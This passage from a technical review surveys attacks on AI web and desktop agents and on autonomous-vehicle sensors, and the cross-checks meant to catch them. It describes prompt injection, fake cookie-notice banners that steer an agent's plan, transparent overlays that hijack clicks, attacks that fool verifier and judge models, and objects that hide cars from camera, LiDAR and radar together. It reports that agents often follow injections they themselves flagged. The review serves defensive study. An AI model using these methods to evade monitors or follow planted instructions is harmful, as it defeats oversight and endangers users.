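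In a smaller test with a real browser, the gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones. The other five triggered the confirmation requests described earlier, so the user could still have completed them. With only 35 harmless tasks, the true share of interruptions could be from about 6% to 29%.

The researchers also attacked the verifiers directly. In four of its five attack categories, the accessibility-tree reader accepted the false claim all 100 times, even after the researchers had strengthened the system. The complete gate still blocked all 1,700 attacks in this test, but it needed each of four repairs to do so. Without the repair that detects lookalike characters in images, all 100 attacks of that kind got through.

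A separate stress test found a much larger weakness. Removing or renaming the fields that the parser relied on succeeded in 428 of 600 attempts, while changing the content, for example with lookalike or invisible characters, failed in all 493. Zhang, Zheng and Yang note that an attacker would have to compromise the system's infrastructure to tamper with the fields, and they describe the parser as a basic version rather than a finished product. Even so, a verifier that treats a missing field as harmless is a poor basis for the gate.

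The researchers compared the gate with language models that judged whether an action was safe. A GPT-5.4 judge allowed 99% of unsafe actions. Giving it the list of required facts reduced this to 91%, and the best version allowed 79% while blocking 29% of harmless actions. The gate allowed no unsafe actions on the same kind of benchmark tasks, but the researchers had supplied it with correct certificates for those tasks, so the comparison favors it. The judges' results varied greatly between tests. Another GPT-5.4 judge, with a different design, stopped all 40 ordinary unsafe actions and allowed 7 of 30 written to mislead it.

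The gate adds little delay, taking less than 200 milliseconds per task in the main test to collect the evidence and decide. The harder problem is that an attacker can make the channels agree. This also limits the screenshot-against-DOM check that Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

### Comparing the target with the agent's explanation

*Visual Confused Deputy* proposes a different check on clicks. The check compares the part of the screenshot around the click with a library of permitted and restricted buttons. It also compares the agent's written reasoning with a library of acceptable and dangerous intentions. The check takes about 14 milliseconds per click.

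The agent's reasoning relies on the same screenshot as its actions, so it can't serve as an independent check on the screen. If someone has swapped two buttons in that screenshot, the agent will mistakenly explain its click as acknowledging an alert. In the researchers' tests of this situation, the text check found nothing wrong, while the image check identified the restricted button. The image check therefore needs a genuine screenshot, obtained through a route the attacker doesn't control.

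The researchers used 260 screenshots from professional software to test several ways of combining the two checks. For each screenshot, they simulated one correct click and three wrong ones. They also tested 20 cases with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", where the same button could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose. The table gives *F1 scores*, which combine the share of bad clicks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

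| Rule | Wrong clicks in professional software | Dangerous use of plain buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Image check alone | 0.889 | 0 |
| Block if either check flags the click | 0.915 | 1 |
| Require both checks to agree | 0.779 | 0 |

Requiring agreement did badly in professional software because the text check misjudged 24% of correct clicks. Three-quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, so blocking every click would have scored 0.857. The better rule caught 87% of wrong clicks but blocked 11% of correct ones. If those errors were independent, an agent making 20 correct clicks would have about a 91% chance of having at least one of them blocked.

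In the plain-button test, the image check caught nothing because the buttons looked identical, while the text check caught everything. The dangerous explanations were explicit, such as a statement that the agent was sending stolen API keys, so the result suggests that the text check can stop a hijacked agent that openly describes its new goal. But if a false page convinced an agent to send money to the wrong person, the agent would give an innocent explanation, and the text check would probably accept it.

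Both libraries need examples from the setting where the agent works. When the researchers used one benchmark's text library on another benchmark, the check blocked every harmless instruction.

### Changes between looking and clicking

Even if every channel is accurate when the agent looks, the page can change before it clicks. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between looking and clicking on ten desktop tasks. It averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2. The delay is mostly the time the model needs to choose an action.

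Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed during this gap, and every agent failed in at least one way. They tested three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, so that a pop-up or an advertisement appears where the intended button was. Agents that click on a position failed, while those that name an element often succeeded. One agent read the page's structure but clicked by position, and it failed too.
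- The data changes. A ticket costs $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks, although the user set a limit of $600. Naming the right button doesn't help, because the button is still the right one.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password, and the agent may keep retrying with codes that are no longer valid.

These failures can happen without an attacker, because ordinary websites load advertisements and update prices all the time. But an attacker who controls the page can choose when it changes.

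The defence compares the page with its earlier state. Jiang and colleagues' version records changes to the DOM and to the size of visible elements while the model is computing its next action. If it has recorded a change by the time the agent is ready to click, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This reduces the unprotected gap from seconds to around a tenth of a second. The defence ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but a live price or a countdown could still interrupt the agent repeatedly, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

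Xu's version works on the whole desktop, where other programs can open windows that a browser's DOM doesn't contain. Just before the click, it takes a new screenshot and checks for changes in the area around the click, the rest of the screen, and the list of open windows. In 180 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, another program covered the target or displayed a new window between the agent's observation and its click, and the check stopped the action every time. No single comparison would have been enough. For example, comparing the window lists missed a window that had existed but been invisible when the agent looked.

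The check raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 10%. Xu also set the thresholds on a quiet desktop. The check cancels the action if more than 0.2% of pixels outside the click area change noticeably. On a 1920 × 1080 screen that is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide, so a video or an animated advertisement could easily trigger it.

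Screen comparison largely missed an attack that placed a transparent layer over a web page. The attacker could run code in the user's desktop session and added the layer after the agent had looked at the page. The page's appearance didn't change, but the layer intercepted the agent's click and sent the form to the attacker. Without a defence, the attack worked in all 45 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 91% of trials with GPT-4o. With screen comparison running, it worked in 44 of 45 trials with Claude, and an unrelated animation triggered the only alarm.

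More sensitive thresholds wouldn't help, because the DOM differed but the pixels didn't. Xu proposes adding a check of the page's structure but didn't test one.

### The same injection as text and as pixels

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect an injection equally well in different representations of a page. Its dataset has 38,675 pairs of pages, identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections came from websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Every page is available as HTML, Markdown (a simplified text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

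The researchers made sure that each injection appeared in all four versions. The pages show how much a model's reading depends on the format, but they can't show how well a cross-check finds hidden text, because there is no mismatch to find.

| Detector | Accessibility tree: injections caught | Accessibility tree: false alarm rate | Screenshot: injections caught | Screenshot: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
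| BrowseSafe-Guard | 92% | 6% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90% | 26% | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 71% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 39% | 25% | 7% |

GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 0.78 on accessibility trees to 0.38 on screenshots, partly because it raised far fewer alarms of any kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 also raised fewer alarms on screenshots, where its F1 score was lower but its overall accuracy was slightly higher. Chen and colleagues used these pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which has separate small models for text and screenshots. It did about equally well on both, so poor results on screenshots aren't inevitable. But the researchers tested only small or inexpensive general models on screenshots, so the results don't show how the strongest ones would do. On text, the best general model was GPT-6 Astra, which still flagged about 14% of harmless pages.

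Models also caught different attacks in different text formats. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of injections in its best single format, and 88% when an alarm in any of three text formats counted. Counting any alarm also means a false alarm rate of at least 35%, because that was the rate in its worst format alone. The extra detections don't come from independent evidence, since the same model read the same content three times.

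*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also combines two signals from one source, a screenshot. It measures how smooth the screenshot looks and searches it for text that urges an action. Its F1 score was 0.75, slightly better than a GPT-4o detector's 0.71, and it was eight times faster. But anyone who can replace the screenshot controls both signals.

An agent can detect an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. A separate program therefore has to stop the action when an alarm is raised, as in the design by Zhang, Zheng and Yang, because the agent can't be relied on to stop itself.

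The original injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks against the seven agents that Chen and colleagues tested with an adaptive attacker. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task and could revise the injection after every failure, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and to 95% against Kimi K2.

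## When one attacker corrupts both channels

*Joint corruption* is an attack that makes two or more channels support the same falsehood, so a cross-check finds no disagreement. Researchers studying power grids proved how far this can go years before others tried it on cars and web agents.

### Why the residual can stay the same

A power company can't observe the state of its whole grid directly. Meters at many points send readings to a control centre, where software estimates the state that best fits them. There are more readings than unknowns, so the software can check the readings against one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who knows the grid's layout can defeat this check, whatever threshold the company sets for flagging a mismatch.

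They write the readings as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* lists the readings, *x* the unknown quantities and *e* the meters' random errors. The matrix *H* describes what each meter would read for a given state of the grid. The software finds the best-fitting state, *x̂*, and calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*. It raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold from the same chi-square distribution as the vehicle checks.

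Now suppose an attacker adds false amounts to the readings, and these amounts equal *Hc* for some vector *c*. They are then exactly the changes that the meters would have shown if the true state had changed by *c*. The best-fitting state moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The false terms cancel, so if the original readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is. Lowering the threshold or adding up residuals over time doesn't help, because the attack doesn't change the residuals.

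For example, two sensors measure the distance to a car 40 metres away, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The last column is their squared disagreement divided by the variance of that disagreement. At a 1% false alarm rate, a value above 6.63 raises an alarm.

| Attack | Sensor A | Sensor B | Average | Disagreement | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 m | 39.8 m | 40.0 m | 0.4 m | 0.32 |
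| A shifted by 5 m | 45.2 m | 39.8 m | 42.5 m | 5.4 m | 58.3, alarm |
| Both shifted by 5 m | 45.2 m | 44.8 m | 45.0 m | 0.4 m | 0.32 |
| A shifted by 5 m, B by 4 m | 45.2 m | 43.8 m | 44.5 m | 1.4 m | 3.92 |

When the attacker shifts both readings by 5 metres, the test statistic is the same as with no attack, but the software's estimate of the distance it has left to brake increases by 5 metres. A shift of 500 metres would also pass. The last row shows that the two shifts needn't match exactly, because the check has to tolerate some ordinary measurement error. In a longer version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) study attacks that exploit this tolerance to do more damage.

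The algebra also shows that one channel the attacker can't reach is enough to expose a large shift. If the attacker can't alter sensor B, any false amount added to sensor A changes the residual, because both sensors measure the same distance.

A third, uncorrupted sensor may not be enough to show which reading is true. Suppose it correctly reads 40.0 metres while the attacker raises the other two readings from 40.0 to 45.0. The average is 43.3 metres, which is 3.3 metres from the true reading but only 1.7 from the false ones. Liu and colleagues describe an older procedure for power grids that removes whichever reading has the largest normalised residual. Here it would remove the only true reading and leave two false ones that agree.

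Having many channels gives less protection than it seems to, because protection depends on how many of them measure the particular fact the attacker wants to change. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker could usually set one unknown quantity to a chosen false value by altering just 10 of them, probably because each part of a grid directly affects only a few meters.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the practical difficulties. Maintenance and breakdowns often change a grid's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in places secured against intruders, and an experienced operator might notice that something is wrong. The proof also uses a linear model, which is less accurate for large grids. Some of these difficulties are smaller for a car. Its camera and LiDAR stay in the same positions relative to each other from day to day, so an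 attacker who learned their alignment once could probably keep using it.

### One object in front of several sensors

An attacker can falsify several channels at once by putting something in front of all the sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this on the fusion software in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. They assumed an attacker who knows the software completely, can record the chosen road in advance, and can leave an object on it. They used ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, with slightly altered shapes. Because an object's shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points, one alteration can mislead the software behind both sensors.

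The researchers inserted each of three kinds of altered object into 100 recorded road scenes, and the systems missed them more than 91% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers had a real car with a LiDAR early in the project, but lost access to it and never ran the full-size test with a camera. In the LiDAR-only test, the software detected an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 scans and an altered one in only 1 of 108. They tested the two sensors together on a model road at less than a sixth of full size, where the software missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and an ordinary cone at 1 of 20. All the positions corresponded to a real distance of 3 to 3.5 metres, too close for a moving car to have much chance of stopping. The model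 test shows that the attack can work on real sensors, but not that it keeps working as a car approaches.

Comparing the two lists of detected objects would have raised no alarm, because the altered cone was missing from both. In the simulated drives, this was true of every frame. But the sensors still recorded the cone. It reflected laser pulses and should have cast a LiDAR shadow, so a check that searches the LiDAR data for unexplained shadows, like Hau and Demetriou's, might find an obstacle that both detectors miss.

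Cao and colleagues tried defences aimed at the detectors themselves. The best one smoothed the sensor data and reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making an ordinary cone harder to detect. They expected that an attacker who prepared for the smoothing could get past it. They also suggested adding radar, but warned that an object's shape can affect radar data too.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the warning was justified. The researchers drove a car fitted with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar towards another car, from 30 metres away to 5. Without an attack, the software for each sensor detected the other car in at least 97% of frames. When two drones held small objects near that car, the software for all three sensors missed it at once in 90% of 351 frames. The researchers counted the car as detected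 if even one sensor's software found it, so a different rule for combining the three results would not have helped.

The few remaining detections all came within 15 metres of the car, and even between 10 and 5 metres the software detected it in only 24% of frames. Tracking software may discard such brief detections as false alarms. When the researchers fed the results into Apollo's planning software, it drove into the car in both test scenes, though no real car was crashed. Without the attack, it stopped 8 metres short. The attack also worked without drones. With the objects disguised as advertising on the target car, the LiDAR software detected the car in 6% of frames, the camera software in 1% and the radar software in none.

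Another of their experiments measured how much a third channel helps, using 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar data. An earlier object, designed by other researchers to fool only a camera and a LiDAR, never hid the target car from the full system because the radar always detected the car. The new objects, designed to fool radar as well, hid the car 94% of the time. Adding a channel can therefore defeat every existing attack of a given kind and still offer little protection once someone designs an attack for the new combination. Retraining the detectors to resist the new objects reduced the attack's success rate to about 50%.

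### False signals that agree

An attacker can also make the channels agree on an object that isn't there, rather than hide a real one. This may take only one false signal, as when Hallyburton and colleagues placed false LiDAR points in line with a real car. They call this the *frustum attack*, after the region of space behind a box in the camera image. The attack changes only the LiDAR data, but both channels end up supporting the same falsehood.

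In terms of the power-grid algebra, the attacker changes the distance but not the direction, so the two channels still agree on everything they both measure. A radar or a second camera would provide another distance measurement for comparison, provided the attacker couldn't falsify that too.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) studies an attacker who sends coordinated signals to the camera and the LiDAR so that both record the same nonexistent car or pedestrian. Khan and Hasan built no attack hardware, but edited 400 recorded scenes to contain what the sensors would record if both signals worked. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), including 176 of the 200 with cars and 166 of the 200 with pedestrians. Its average confidence in the phantoms it detected was 0.75 for cars but 0.56 for pedestrians, not far above the 0.5 needed to count as a detection.

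This doesn't show that editing the camera image contributed to the attack's success. The detector was PointPillars, which was originally designed for LiDAR data alone, and Zhu and colleagues used it as their LiDAR detector. Khan and Hasan describe attaching information from the camera image to the LiDAR points before PointPillars receives them, so the false image could have had an effect. But they don't report testing the attack with only the LiDAR data or only the image edited.

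Sun and colleagues fooled LiDAR detectors about 80% of the time with false points alone, so the false points could account for most of the 85.5%. The missing comparison, a run of the same 400 scenes with unaltered images, would settle the question. If the success rate stayed near 85%, altering the images was unnecessary against this detector. If it fell below 5%, as it did for most of the fused detectors that Hallyburton and colleagues tested with crude fakes, the agreement between the channels fooled the system.

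The experiment also did not include an explicit cross-check. A comparison of positions would presumably accept a well-aligned phantom, but that conclusion comes from the algebra rather than from the 342 detections.

### Web pages that control both the screen and the code

On the web, an attacker can corrupt both channels without extra equipment, because one piece of code produces both the screenshot and the DOM. Foerster and colleagues studied how much a cross-check helps CaMeL-NOVA, an agent they designed to resist prompt injection.

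CaMeL-NOVA divides the work between two models. Before the agent looks at the screen, a planning model writes the complete plan, with branches for situations the agent might meet. A perception model then looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, such as where a button is. Text on a web page can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads it. But false content can still make the perception model give a wrong answer, which sends the agent down a branch that suits the attacker. The researchers call this *branch steering*.

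Their main example uses cookie notices. Many websites open with one, so the plan usually includes a step to find and close it. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertising banner, and an agent that tried to close it went to the attacker's site.

They then added a check in which another model compared the proposed click with the DOM. Its success depended on what the advertiser could write:

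- In a standard Google banner, the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link. The DOM still labelled that part of the page as an advertisement, so the check could recognise the fake.
- In an HTML5 banner, the advertiser supplies code too. The DOM then described the fake as a cookie notice, just as the screenshot did, and the check failed.

Even with the standard banner, the check flagged only 6 of 10 attacks. The attack sometimes failed for another reason, which was that the plan searched specifically for a button and the banner contained only a picture and a link. The researchers suggest that such narrower searches could be a useful defence.

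A stronger version of the check added a model from a different developer, which reviewed the screenshot and the perception model's answer. It flagged 5 of 10 attacks that used HTML5 banners. With only ten runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. False alarms also interrupted harmless tasks. In up to five attempts at each of 17 such tasks, the DOM check raised a false alarm on 4 tasks, and the version with the extra model on 3. Nearly all of these involved genuine cookie notices that the check mistook for fakes.

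In a second attack, an altered banner image misled the perception model. The user wanted a database of natural products, but the model chose a link to a particular drug and explained that the drug was a natural product. The reviewing model accepted this, although the researchers had set it to favour security even if that meant many false alarms. The DOM was accurate, the image looked like harmless noise, and the explanation fitted the request. The attacker had to fool only the perception model, so the reviewing model is a less independent check than its different developer suggests. The researchers give one example and no success rate, which shows that the review can fail but not how often.

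Attackers have also hidden instructions in both text and images. If an attacker coordinates the two so that they agree, a check that compares them will find no mismatch.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang attacked two channels at once in their own system, which allows an action only after separate verifiers have certified the facts it depends on. None of their 300 joint attacks got past the verifiers, which they had already strengthened. They call these attacks "trivial" because each strengthened verifier had already stopped its half of the attack when tested alone, so both miss rates, and therefore their product, were zero.

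They also ran 100 joint attacks on a pair of verifiers without the improvements. Each verifier accepted its half of every attack, so all 100 got through, a result that was again certain before the test began.

These tests confirm that combining two weak checks doesn't produce a strong one. They can't show what happens between the extremes, where the result depends on how often the verifiers miss the same attacks. Measuring those cases would require verifiers that sometimes fail and attacks designed to make them fail together. The researchers list attackers who control several sources of evidence among the threats their results don't cover.

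### What a joint attack costs the attacker

A designer can reasonably reply that a cross-check doesn't have to be perfect if it makes attacks much harder. How much harder depends on how the attacker corrupts both channels. The table compares each study's assumptions and test methods.

| Study | What the attacker must reach | Timing | Knowledge | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Every meter that the false change affects | All the false readings in one estimate | The grid's current layout | Simulated grids |
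| Cao and colleagues | A place on the road | No coordination | All details of the detection software | LiDAR at full size; camera and LiDAR together in miniature |
| Zhu and colleagues | A place near or on the target car | A few seconds of hovering, or none if the objects are on the car | All details of the detection software | Camera, LiDAR and radar on a real car |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | The LiDAR | One signal, in line with a real object | No details of the detector's internals | Recorded driving data |
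| Khan and Hasan | A line of sight to both sensors | Two signals in the same processing cycle | The sensor types and an estimate of their alignment | Edited recordings |
| Foerster and colleagues | Advertising space on a page | No coordination | The task, the tools and roughly the plan; also the perception model's internals for the altered picture | Agent software in a test environment |
| Zhang, Zheng and Yang | Content that two verifiers read | No coordination | A way to fool each verifier | Synthetic test cases |

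Corrupting two sensors with separate signals is difficult. Khan and Hasan assume an attacker beside or above the road with two devices, who delivers both signals within tens of milliseconds of each other and keeps adjusting them as the car moves. Sunlight and sensor noise would make this harder. Zhu and colleagues considered launching existing attacks on a camera, a LiDAR and a radar at the same time, and called the necessary timing "almost mission impossible". In the radar attacks they reviewed, researchers had usually connected their transmitter to the victim's radar by wire, or kept both stationary.

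Errors in coordination also accumulate. If two false signals line up in 80% of frames, independently from one frame to the next, they will line up in ten consecutive frames only about 11% of the time. Requiring the channels to agree for a full second could therefore stop many attacks of this kind, but it would also delay the response to a real pedestrian.

But an attacker who can corrupt both channels with one object or one web page doesn't need to coordinate separate attacks. The attacks with the strongest physical evidence all work this way. Cao and colleagues chose a single object partly because separate attacks would cost more and require precise timing, so the difficulty of coordination seems to have led attackers to a cheaper method rather than stopped them.

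Most of the attacker's effort then goes into preparation. When Zhu and colleagues calculated where to place their objects, the objects hid the car in 94% of attempts, compared with only 1% when they chose the positions at random. An attacker who copied only the general idea would probably fail. Both teams assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detection software, which is harder to get for a secret commercial system than for open-source software, though an attacker might buy or rent the same model of car and study it.

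The attacker's knowledge doesn't have to be exact, though. The objects that Cao and colleagues designed for one fusion system worked on others about 75% of the time on average. The attacker can also reuse an object, choose the road and wait for suitable weather. In a power grid, by contrast, knowledge of the layout goes out of date, so the attacker has to keep updating it.

The design of the fusion system also affects how hard it is to attack. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each sensor influenced the result in seven systems. In the one that kept the detections separate until the end, the three sensors had roughly equal influence, so an attacker would probably have to fool all of them. The systems that combined data earlier often relied mainly on one sensor. In one of these, the LiDAR had 81% of the influence and the camera 19%. An attacker may be able to fool such a system without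 a joint attack.

For web agents, cost can even favour the attacker, who may need only an advertisement, while the defender pays for additional models to examine the page repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues tried 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Model fees were $5.40 without the checks, $11.57 with the DOM check and $18.37 with the reviewing model as well. This excludes the perception model, which the researchers ran on their own hardware.

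More serious harm requires more from the attacker. Foerster and colleagues point out that redirecting an agent to another site takes just one wrong answer about a common element, such as a cookie notice. Diverting a payment takes at least two consistent false answers, for example about the locations of the recipient field and the confirm button. The user's task must also already include a payment, and the user must be logged in at the right moment. Stealing data requires a plan that reads the data and sends something elsewhere. The researchers inferred this ranking from the structure of the plans and did not test attacks on payments or private data. Still, the ranking gives designers a reason to require more independent evidence for a payment than for closing a cookie notice.

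## Deciding which channel to believe and what the agent does next

After an alarm, an agent has two conflicting reports and still has to act. Checking more channels can sometimes show which report is false. When it can't, the agent needs a response that does little harm whichever report is true.

### How many false sensors a vote can tolerate

A camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 40 metres, and a radar measures it as 45. If either reading could be false, the agent can't tell from these two readings alone which to believe. If a LiDAR also reads 40 metres, a majority vote selects 40, which is right as long as at most one of the three readings is false. But if an attacker has falsified both the camera and LiDAR readings, the vote selects the false distance.

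Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that exact recovery of a system's state is guaranteed only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. They assume that the attacker controls up to *q* sensors, always the same ones, and can change those readings by any amount. The defender knows how the system's state changes over time but not which sensors are false. The limit arises because exact recovery is impossible if two different states could each explain all the readings with no more than *q* false sensors.

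| Sensors measuring the distance | Example readings | False sensors tolerated | With one more false sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40, 45 | None | No basis for choosing |
| Three | 40, 40, 45 | One | Two matching false readings win the vote |
| Five | 40, 40, 40, 45, 45 | Two | Three matching false readings win the vote |

A fourth sensor tolerates no more than three do, because two false readings would produce a tie.

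A majority of honest sensors isn't enough if some of them can't measure the fact in question. The defender can work out the true state exactly when, for every pair of different states, more than 2*q* sensors would at some point read differently in one state than in the other. This means the defender must still be able to work out the state after removing any 2*q* sensors.

Suppose a car has three sensors that measure position and two that measure only speed. Only the position sensors can distinguish two states with the same speed but different positions, so the car can tolerate one false sensor rather than two. With two position sensors and three speed sensors, it couldn't tolerate any. Speed is better protected because all five sensors help to check it. The position sensors contribute because successive positions reveal how fast the car is moving.

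Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems reach the best possible tolerance, meaning that a system with randomly chosen numbers would reach it with probability 1. Ordinary vehicle designs can easily be exceptions because their numbers aren't random. For example, a speed sensor has exactly zero response to a change in position.

Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data can take a very long time when there are many sensors. The researchers propose a faster calculation that minimises the total mismatch, although it may tolerate fewer false sensors. For a single distance, it gives the median of the readings. The five readings in the table have a median of 40 metres and an average of 42. If the attacker changed the two false readings to 4,000 metres, the median would still be 40, but the average would rise to 1,624.

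### Acting without knowing which channel is false

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks too severe for the system's state to be recovered exactly. Its controller changes the planned action as little as possible while ensuring that it is safe in every state consistent with the readings.

The number of possible states the defender must consider depends on how redundant the sensors are. Let *s* be the largest number of sensors that could be giving false readings. If the defender can still work out the state after removing any 2*s* sensors, only the true state remains possible. If the defender can do this after removing any *s* sensors but not any 2*s*, there may be several possible states, but only finitely many. If removing *s* sensors can also leave the state undetermined, there may be infinitely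 many.

If one sensor reads 40 metres, another reads 45, and at most one of them is wrong, the obstacle is at one of those two distances. A car that leaves enough room for an obstacle at 40 metres is safe in both cases. But sometimes no action is safe in every possible case, such as when there may be a pedestrian just ahead and a truck close behind. The method also needs an accurate linear model of the system, and the researchers tested it only in numerical examples.

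### Majority votes in self-driving cars

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a car following another vehicle with a camera, a radar and a LiDAR. Some of the sensors call for strong braking and others don't. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real needs to brake and calls for needless braking in 1% of safe situations, with independent errors:

| Rule | Real needs to brake missed | Needless braking in safe situations |
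|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if any of the three calls for it | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Brake only if all three call for it | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Brake if at least two call for it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argued against the second rule because it triples needless braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*. Of the rules here, only majority voting reduces both kinds of error.

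*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses majority voting among three subsystems to reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing directly that a car makes fewer than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours would take more than a billion hours of driving. If each subsystem has an error probability of at most *p*, the majority has an error probability of at most 3*cp*², where *c* allows for dependence between the subsystems and equals 1 if they are independent. If they are independent, each subsystem could make an error about once in 55,000 hours and the majority would still meet the target.

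An attacker can undermine this calculation by making errors coincide. If every error affects two subsystems at once, *c* rises to 1/*p* and the limit becomes 3*p*, which is no better than one subsystem alone. The objects that hid a car from camera, LiDAR and radar together would defeat the vote this way.

Voting also works only when a question has few possible answers. If three systems each draw the lane in a slightly different place, there may be no majority. Mobileye therefore gives the three systems different roles. A "primary" system proposes a path, and a "guardian" checks whether it is safe. If the guardian rejects the path, the car uses one from the third system, the "fallback". For a yes-or-no braking decision, this arrangement is equivalent to a majority vote.

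BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a related design, described in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). One part of the system uses all the sensors together to plan a comfortable drive. Separately, each sensor channel supplies its own safety limit. The car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of these limits, so one false channel can't cause an emergency manoeuvre by itself.

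### Matching the response to the action

Many agents have too few independent channels for a vote. The right response then depends on how much time the agent has and whether it can undo the action.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a channel | Other evidence shows which one is false | Discarding the true one |
| Widen the uncertainty | The disagreement is small | A large false value still moves the estimate |
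| Slow down or stop | Stopping is safe | An attacker can stop the agent at will |
| Switch to a fallback | The fallback has separate inputs | It may depend on the false channel |
| Ask a person | The decision can wait | The person may see the same false information |
| Refuse the action | A mistake would be irreversible | A legitimate task remains undone |

Widening a suspect channel's uncertainty gives it less weight. If two equally trusted sensors disagree by 5 metres, fusion puts the estimate halfway between their readings. Tripling one sensor's assumed standard deviation cuts its weight from 50% to 10%, so the estimate is only half a metre from the other sensor's reading. But with a disagreement of 500 metres, the suspect sensor would still pull the estimate 50 metres away from the other's reading.

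**A car in traffic.** In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when its camera detects a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and its LiDAR doesn't. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, would stop the car in 48 metres, so it can start slowing at once, collect more readings, and speed up again if they show an empty road. This is safe whether or not the pedestrian exists, and it is less likely to cause a rear-end collision than an emergency stop. If the pedestrian were 25 metres away, gentle braking wouldn't stop the car in time, and it would have to brake hard on weaker evidence.

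A drone in flight can't simply stop, since even hovering requires sensor data. Many drones land when something fails, but *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) warns that a drone that does this may come down somewhere dangerous or in the attacker's hands. It may be safer to keep flying on the remaining sensors until the drone reaches a suitable place to land.

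An agent can usually delay a payment, but the user may never get the money back once it is sent. If a mistaken payment would lose $5,000 and confirming takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 5,000. It should show the user evidence from outside the suspect page, such as a saved list of recipients, because someone who sees only the false page may approve the payment. If the evidence contradicts the payment, the agent should refuse it, as in the gate that allows, asks or blocks.

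Slowing down can also help when a fallback lacks better sensors. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) studied an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. When a detector flagged a likely vision failure, one fallback switched to other sensors, including GPS, and another slowed the aircraft. In two examples, slowing down kept the aircraft on the runway when the camera-based controller would have steered it off.

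### Alarms that an attacker causes on purpose

An attacker may want to trigger the alarm itself. If a delivery robot stops whenever its camera and LiDAR disagree, anyone who can falsify one of them can disable the robot without getting it to accept any particular false reading. Adding a third sensor under the same rule makes this easier, because the attacker has another sensor to choose from.

The number of channels that must support an action determines how hard it is to force or block that action. With five channels, the trade-off is:

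| Channels that must support the action | False channels needed to force a wrong action | False channels needed to block a right one |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Five |
| Two | Two | Four |
| Three | Three | Three |
| Four | Four | Two |
| Five | Five | One |

Requiring three of the five channels to support an action protects equally against forcing it and blocking it, because the attacker needs a majority of the channels for either. For a payment, it may be worth requiring four or five, since a blocked payment usually causes only a delay. Choosing a threshold for emergency braking is harder because braking wrongly and failing to brake can both injure someone. With only two channels, an attacker who controls one can either force the action or block it, whatever the rule.

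A less drastic response also gives an attacker less to gain from triggering false alarms. If a car brakes gently at each alarm instead of making an emergency stop, the attacker can only slow it down. Repeatedly asking users for confirmation is also risky, because they may learn to approve requests without looking.

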